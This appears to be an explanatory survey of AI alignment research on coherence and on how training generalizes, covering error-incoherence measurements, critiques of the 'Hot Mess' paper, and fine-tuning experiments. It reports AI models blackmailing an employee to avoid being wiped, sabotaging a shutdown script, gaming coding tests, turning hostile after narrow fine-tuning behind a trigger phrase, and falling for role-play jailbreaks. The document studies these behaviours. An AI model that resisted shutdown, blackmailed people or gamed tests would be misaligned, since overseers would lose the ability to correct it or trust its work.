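Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

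For example, suppose two models each try 30 times to write code that passes a test. A pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the target is 1.

| | Passes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 6 of 30 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 24 of 30 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

The stronger model fails a quarter as often, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. On tests like this one, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failed attempt, another attempt at the same test would succeed. For a single test, this equals the pass rate.

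With several tests, error-incoherence adds information that the pass rate doesn't contain. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half has an error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0%. A model that passes each test half the time has the same error but an error-incoherence of 50%.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a harder test of scientific reasoning. They also fixed problems in real software and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. On MMLU and GPQA, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance on those tests comes from both the change of examples and random sampling.

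### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. In the software tasks, it also rose with the number of actions the models took. The relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size.

Some of the safety questions are close to questions about preference. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest. They also removed the answer options from the safety questions and used another model to convert each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. With few exceptions, the replies varied more in meaning on questions that required longer reasoning.

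Difficulty could explain the trend, because models reason longer about harder questions. One commenter called the result trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks, but making more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. In the table, the model that fails more often has the lower error-incoherence.

To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. Another critic argues that this still doesn't settle the conclusion, because a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. For example, a quick look at a chemistry question might support only answer B, while a long derivation could plausibly end at B, C or D. The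 longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model was answering it.

The researchers also changed the amount of reasoning directly by raising the reasoning budget that users can set. This improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a sign that a model's errors will vary, but there is little evidence that giving the model more time to reason causes the variation. A model that is unsure of an answer might reason longer and answer less consistently.

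Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because models backtrack and correct more of their mistakes. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when Qwen3 wrote "Wait" more often.

Combining several attempts had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the stronger model in the table followed this pattern, averaging four attempts would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. With 32 attempts, error-incoherence would be 11%. This method is often impractical for agents, because an irreversible action, such as deleting a database,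 can't be averaged with other attempts after it has been taken.

### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up more of the remaining error.

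Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar upward tendency on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 family did not show one on MMLU. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence. The two results are compatible, because a model's answers can become more consistent overall while the few remaining errors become less consistent.

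Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But these networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

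### Objections and the authors' reply

In the essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM accepts the finding about longer tasks but disputes the claims about model size and future AI. One objection is that lacking an ability is different from having a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment miss the lowest point because they can't follow the path to it, and nothing suggests they are aiming for another point. Similarly, a language model may give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times because it has learned a common misconception.

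Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a particular way. That is true, but it means bias can come from either ignorance or unwanted goals, so high bias is not enough to show that a model has a goal.

RobertM also points out that the share of error due to variance is uninformative when total error is tiny. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a high error-incoherence because almost all of its error is variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. RobertM sees no reason why the first model's high score should make anyone less worried that it will pursue harmful goals.

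Sohl-Dickstein answered that it would be a much better position, since any unwanted goal would be less likely to persist across copies of the model or over time. The measure supports the claim about copies more directly than the claim about time. If one run in a thousand consistently pursued a harmful goal for three weeks, the error would look random across the thousand runs, but that run would be no less dangerous.

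RobertM argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions, and RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that error-incoherence clearly rises in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. Those two are the 2023 opinion survey and the bowl experiment, while the third, which tests language models, gives mixed results. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that greater size does not reliably reduce error-incoherence.

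The two also disagree about deceptive AI. RobertM says the paper assumes AIs won't be deceptive, while Sohl-Dickstein says a deceptive AI would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which the measure would count as bias. In reply to another commenter, RobertM wrote that deceptive AIs would look friendly while researchers were testing them, and so would look "incoherent" by this measure.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, David Johnston argued that random failures are some evidence against a highly capable system having the wrong goal, because such a system would usually know the best way to pursue its goal and have no reason to act at random. He still called the "Hot Mess" paper's results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another commenter replied that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. For example, a perfect rock-paper-scissors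 player chooses its moves at random because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

The authors accepted some of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". This author distinguished it from the model's error rate and from how similar the errors within a single run are. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" in much of its text. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

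### Relative and absolute coherence

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of coherence, which a commenter on RobertM's essay proposed calling relative and absolute. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can coordinate at all.

The commenter's example is Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. If nine of ten employees at a hypothetical company work toward the same plan, and later 6,000 of 10,000 do, the share working together falls from 90% to 60% even though the number is much larger. Sohl-Dickstein made a similar point in 2023, describing an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, which means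 effectiveness can rise while that fraction falls.

Absolute coherence should increase with capability almost by definition. As another commenter noted, AI companies want models that solve new problems through long chains of steps, which requires every step to work toward the same goal. Relative coherence doesn't have to increase, though. For example, someone who learns a set of theorems from a textbook without connecting them to other mathematics can solve more problems, even though their knowledge is less well integrated than before.

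This distinction also weakens the argument that capable agents will merge their preferences to avoid wasting resources. A third commenter suggested that an agent with limited effort might gain more by pursuing its aims as they are than by first removing the conflicts among them. For example, the AI that wastes two hours of customers' time by using different exchange rates in two departments might leave that conflict alone and find a way to save them 20 hours. It would have reason to resolve the conflict only once that was worth more than its other options.

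Consolidation is a narrower idea than either kind of coherence. An agent can have high relative coherence with many separate preferences, as long as they don't interfere with one another. It can also have high absolute coherence during one project, then pursue something quite different in the next.

### When there is no correct answer

Error-incoherence can only be measured against a correct answer, and most preferences don't have one. Suppose an assistant is always frank in code review and always gentle with distressed users. If researchers treat frankness as correct everywhere, the assistant is wrong every time with distressed users, and all of its error is bias. If they instead treat gentleness as correct with distressed users, it makes no errors. Its variance within each setting is zero either way, so repeated sampling within a setting would show perfect consistency even though the assistant's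 preferences depend on context.

A model with one merged preference could produce the opposite result. If it ranked two options equally, it might choose between them at random in every setting, so its answers would vary even though its ranking stayed the same.

Graham and colleagues argue that a coherent model may give different answers because it is indifferent or because a question has several reasonable readings. They describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they had finished a task. Other researchers later found that this behavior largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Ambiguity in the original instructions, rather than a stable goal of self-preservation, probably explains most of the sabotage.

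To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either have high stakes or have clear answers. One asks whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail back the rest. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is based on entropy:

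H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and eᴴ is the effective number of positions. A model that took one position 18 times and a contradictory one twice would have an H of 0.33, or 1.38 effective positions.

Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average was about 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. These models seldom contradict themselves when a question is clear and the answer matters. But the researchers chose questions they thought a model should answer consistently, which partly reflects what developers train models to say. The result doesn't cover close trade-offs, such as how much honesty to give up for kindness.

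Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves much more often. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 effective positions and gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was. Another, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?" It was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", which suggests a loose association with Hitler more than a stable character.

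The insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, while the Hitler model lost none, so some of the insecure-code model's contradictions may come from reduced ability. In a separate test on models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency to the level of the original GPT-4.1. Extra training on a narrow task can make a model's answers less repeatable, but the effect depends on what else the training includes.

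For preferences, repeated sampling mainly measures noise, and an assistant whose answers vary between runs can still be consistent within each run. If it sometimes reasons its way to favoring honesty and sometimes to favoring kindness, its first answers will vary. Ruthenis's account, in which merging happens mostly during reasoning, would still fit if the assistant then applied the ranking it had reached to every later choice in that run. *The Hot Mess of AI* does not test this, because it scores each attempt by its final answer or result.

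## Training experiments and behavior across settings

Training copies of one model on different material isolates the effect of training, which comparing finished models can't do. Most such experiments count misbehavior, such as blackmail or cheating on tests, rather than measuring how a model trades one value against another. But they do show how much training on one kind of situation changes behavior in others, and the two forecasts differ on that.

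### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, tried to blackmail Kyle into calling off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's behavior in the dilemmas resulted from a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools. Training that had been good enough for chat did not carry over, as one would expect if the model's preferences depended on context.

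In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, many of them from science fiction.

The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request. The tools were useless for the request, and the user's message stayed the same. Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved somewhat faster in the dilemmas. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may therefore have come from surface features of the prompts. Under both views, varied training should broaden a preference, so the improvement doesn't favor either.

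### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways to correct Sonnet 4, measuring how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas, and were surprised by how little this helped.

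For the next set of responses, the researchers gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it now tended to explain why. In one response, it considers altering performance data that is unfair to it, notes that this would falsify records, and decides to object through proper channels.

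In the last set, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
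| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The quality of the advice greatly affected the rate. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the rate was 19%.

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model that trained on advice did best in those audits. Among Anthropic's released models, Sonnet 4.5 also trained on similar dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which did not train on such dilemmas.

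The failure to improve in the audits fits the reinforcement view well. It is harder to explain on that view why the model behaved better itself after learning to advise other people. This could happen if advising and acting use many of the same computations, but researchers could not have used the reinforcement view to predict which examples would transfer. On the consolidation view, a model should tend to learn one principle that covers both advising and acting, because that is simpler than two separate habits.

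The researchers tried many datasets and singled out the advice dataset because it worked, so the result shows that broad transfer is possible, not that it is usual. The model might also have become better at recognizing a contrived test. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have learned about them then, but it could still have recognized them as contrived.

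Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful summary of Anthropic's experience. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not an experimental result, but it comes from a group that investigates such failures in the company's models.

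Other work suggests that training against a test can produce a broad fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, by trying to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks probably makes a fix that works on only one of them less likely. Still, a model can become less deceptive across many tests of deception without its honesty becoming more integrated with its other preferences.

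### Honest answers that teach cheating

The reasons given in a training example can also make behavior worse. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased the wrong test 28% of the time.

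The researchers then kept only the honest solutions, checking many by hand, which left 146. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests before training the model on these solutions. Although the model trained only on honest answers to ordinary requests, it afterward hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in made it hack less often.

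The reasoning before the answers seems to explain this result. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples and said it intended to pass them in 32%. In one example, it has to find the smallest of three numbers and notices that a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considers adding a condition to satisfy the test, then writes a correct program. Training on that example makes the model more likely to write the correct program, but also more likely to think about how to satisfy a wrong test.

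The probability of an example is a product of two factors, where s is the problem, r the reasoning and a the answer:

π(r, a | s) = π(r | s) × π(a | s, r)

Training raises both. In the invented numbers below, it makes each line of reasoning less likely to end in a hack but also changes how often the model thinks about the tests.

| | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
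|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that focus on the tests | 10% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Hacks among those attempts | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Hacks among the other attempts | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Hacks overall | 10.5% | 21.5% | 65% | 31.5% |

Real models followed the same pattern. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before, hacked less. All three still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in. The transfer to other models also makes it unlikely that the effect came only from hidden quirks in GPT-4o-mini's writing.

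Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* distinguished two versions of that idea. The experiment supports the first, that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. The second is a further claim, that training strengthens whatever computations inside the network produced the text. Training makes the same words more likely by whatever change is easiest, which could mean strengthening a different computation. The experiment also trained the model to imitate selected examples, without using reward.

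The stronger claim may be getting harder to test. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text shows less about how it reached an answer.

This experiment and the one on ethical reasoning used almost the same method. In both, researchers wrote an instruction, collected only good outcomes, and trained on them with the instruction removed. Behavior improved when the instruction was to think about ethics and got worse when it was to pass the tests. Together, the results are good evidence that a model learns from how it reached an outcome as well as from the outcome itself, as the reinforcement view holds.

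The results give less support to the forecast that preferences stay narrow, because the training broadened a preference. Deleting the instruction made a tendency that had depended on it appear without it. Another commenter suggested continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning on honest solutions to see whether the hacking persists. If a plain habit of solving the problem eventually displaced the habit of thinking about tests, that would be evidence for the pressure toward simplicity that Ngo describes.

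### Documents about a character, and longer training

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach a model a character directly by training it, before post-training, on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were written to address blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

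Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a description of its intended behavior can determine what it learns from later examples. Models trained on different descriptions and then fine-tuned identically could end up with different values. Suppose two models both learn to recommend the cheaper of two phones, but one was trained on a description saying that its character values thrift, and the other on a description saying that its character distrusts the maker of the more expensive phone. If a user later asks about planning an expensive wedding, only the first model's training would favor suggesting that they spend less.

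This is close to Ngo's point that the same rewards can fit several broad values. It also supports part of the consolidation view, since narrow lessons led to broader values. But the researchers supplied those values in the documents, so the models didn't arrive at them by simplifying preferences they already had.

A model can also know about a character without adopting it. Models trained on the constitution answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference remained in Opus 4.5 and in models whose later training included good answers about their own values.

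To test whether the effects of the documents last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had first been trained on the constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harm-avoidance exercises. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and behavior in the dilemmas continued to improve. Differences between two starting models also lasted through post-training in the politeness experiments by Murthy and colleagues.

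A lasting advantage fits both forecasts, because the documents and the rewards favored the same behavior here. A test in which they conflict would be more informative. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in exercises that encourage hacking. The reinforcement view predicts that a model's behavior will differ more between settings with conflicting rewards as training continues. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the effort a newer model put into similar tasks depended on how the work was framed, and that the difference grew during reinforcement learning.

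### Insecure code and hostile answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated settings. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

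The model's behavior also depended on the apparent reason for the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write it but did not become hostile. Later experiments on reward hacking had a similar result with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior disappeared.

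A later explanation, similar to Ngo's argument from simplicity, is that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful about one subject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice. The models also misbehaved outside medicine, though nothing in the examples required it. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalize changes in its behavior on other subjects. The broadly misbehaving version fit the training examples better for a given amount of change to the weights.

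Another explanation is that the model took on a different character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside such models that is associated with morally bad characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

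The two explanations can both be true. If a network already represents a malicious character, fine-tuning can lead it to give bad medical advice by making that character more likely, which may take a smaller change than learning an exception for medicine. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models with this kind of broad misbehavior. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

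### Merged preferences or a change of character

If preferences merged, training should transfer broadly, but a change of character would also produce broad transfer. If the character changed, many traits should change together, and the model should still be able to adopt the old one.

Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of character, but the resulting preferences can span many subjects and still depend completely on context. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues put insecure code only in examples whose prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model was hostile on many subjects when the phrase was present and behaved normally without it. Harmless examples also restore good behavior quickly, which suggests that the original character was still there.

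These models' answers are not very consistent either. Most of GPT-4o's answers remained harmless. After training on insecure code, the version of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues tested contradicted itself far more than the original did. A single merged preference for harm would not normally produce these results, though a model that hid its aims could also give mostly harmless answers.

A prompting experiment suggests that a set of lessons might bring out a character better when the lessons fit together. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave language models example answers and had them predict how particular groups, such as Democrats or people from a certain country, would answer survey questions. The researchers compared two equally accurate sets of examples, one of them chosen to be coherent, meaning that each answer was easy to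 predict from the others. Predictions were about eight percentage points more accurate with the coherent set on two opinion surveys. On the international survey, the less coherent set was no better than giving no examples.

Mahbub and colleagues did not change the models' weights, so their result can't show what training would do. It fits Marks and colleagues' idea that examples select a character, because consistent examples would identify a character more clearly than conflicting ones.

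The gains from ethical advice are harder to classify. The effect of the AI's name and the success of the fictional stories both suggest that training strengthened the Claude character. But the model may also have learned principles that it applies both when it advises and when it acts. Researchers could test this by presenting the same conflict in both roles. For example, a user might ask whether to report a colleague who pads expense claims, and in another run the model might discover the padded claims while doing the company's accounts. If the model gave loyalty and honesty the same weight in both roles across many such conflicts, a merged preference would be the better explanation.

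The experiments instead measured how often a model did something wrong. In the earlier illustration with a shared preference and context shifts, a lower rate of misbehavior in every setting could come from a stronger shared preference or from smaller shifts, and either would reduce the ratio that indicates consolidation. But the reinforcement view also predicts that reduction when training favors ethical behavior in every setting it includes, as it did here. The researchers also varied the training data rather than the model's capability, so their results bear on whether preferences can broaden, but not on whether greater capability broadens them.

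### Retraining a model to match an assembly

Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to rank events as a simulated citizens' assembly did. They used census data to create the citizens, who varied in age, job, income and ethnicity. The retrained model agreed with the assembly more often. Its preferences on 150 US policy proposals also moved away from those of other language models, which cluster together, and its political bias visibly decreased.

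The model had clearly done more than memorize answers, but the training and test questions used the same forced-choice format. The experiment does not show whether the model's preferences would also change in other tasks, such as drafting a budget or advising a voter.

An assembly is also an odd target for consistency, because a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one citizen ranks lower taxes first, then better schools, then less debt. A second ranks schools first, then debt, then taxes, and a third ranks debt first, then taxes, then schools. Two of the three prefer taxes to schools, two prefer schools to debt, and two prefer debt to taxes. A model that matched these majorities perfectly would have cyclic preferences too. A high rate of agreement therefore measures how well training installed the assembly's preferences, but it is little evidence of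 whether the model's own preferences became more coherent.

### When developers train for consistency

Developers can also train models specifically to be consistent. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of prompts that should get the same response. In some pairs, one prompt is a plain question and the other adds a remark that shouldn't affect the response, such as the user saying that the answer is probably B. In others, one prompt is a harmful request and the other hides the same request inside a role-play.

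The model first responds to the plain prompt. Training then makes that response, y, more likely after the altered prompt by reducing

−log π_θ(y | x′)

The second method penalizes differences between the model's activations on the two prompts. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to defer to a user's mistaken suggestion, but the first was better at stopping the model from giving harmful answers in response to role-plays and similar tricks.

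Consistency training deliberately shrinks the context shifts that the developer chooses. A user's guess should not change the model's answer to a sum, but a user's distress may be a good reason to put things more gently. A developer who paired a calm prompt with a distressed one would be training the model to ignore that reason. The method also trains the model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the plain one, so a mistake in its response to the plain prompt would spread to the altered prompt.

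Consistency training complicates the evidence from newer models. If a developer's next model gives the same answers in more settings, its preferences may have merged as it became more capable, or the developer may have trained it to answer consistently. Only the first explanation would support the consolidation view. Researchers could separate the two by training versions of different sizes, with and without consistency training, and testing them in settings the training didn't cover. If larger versions without consistency training still answered more consistently than smaller ones, the difference would be much harder to attribute to the developer.
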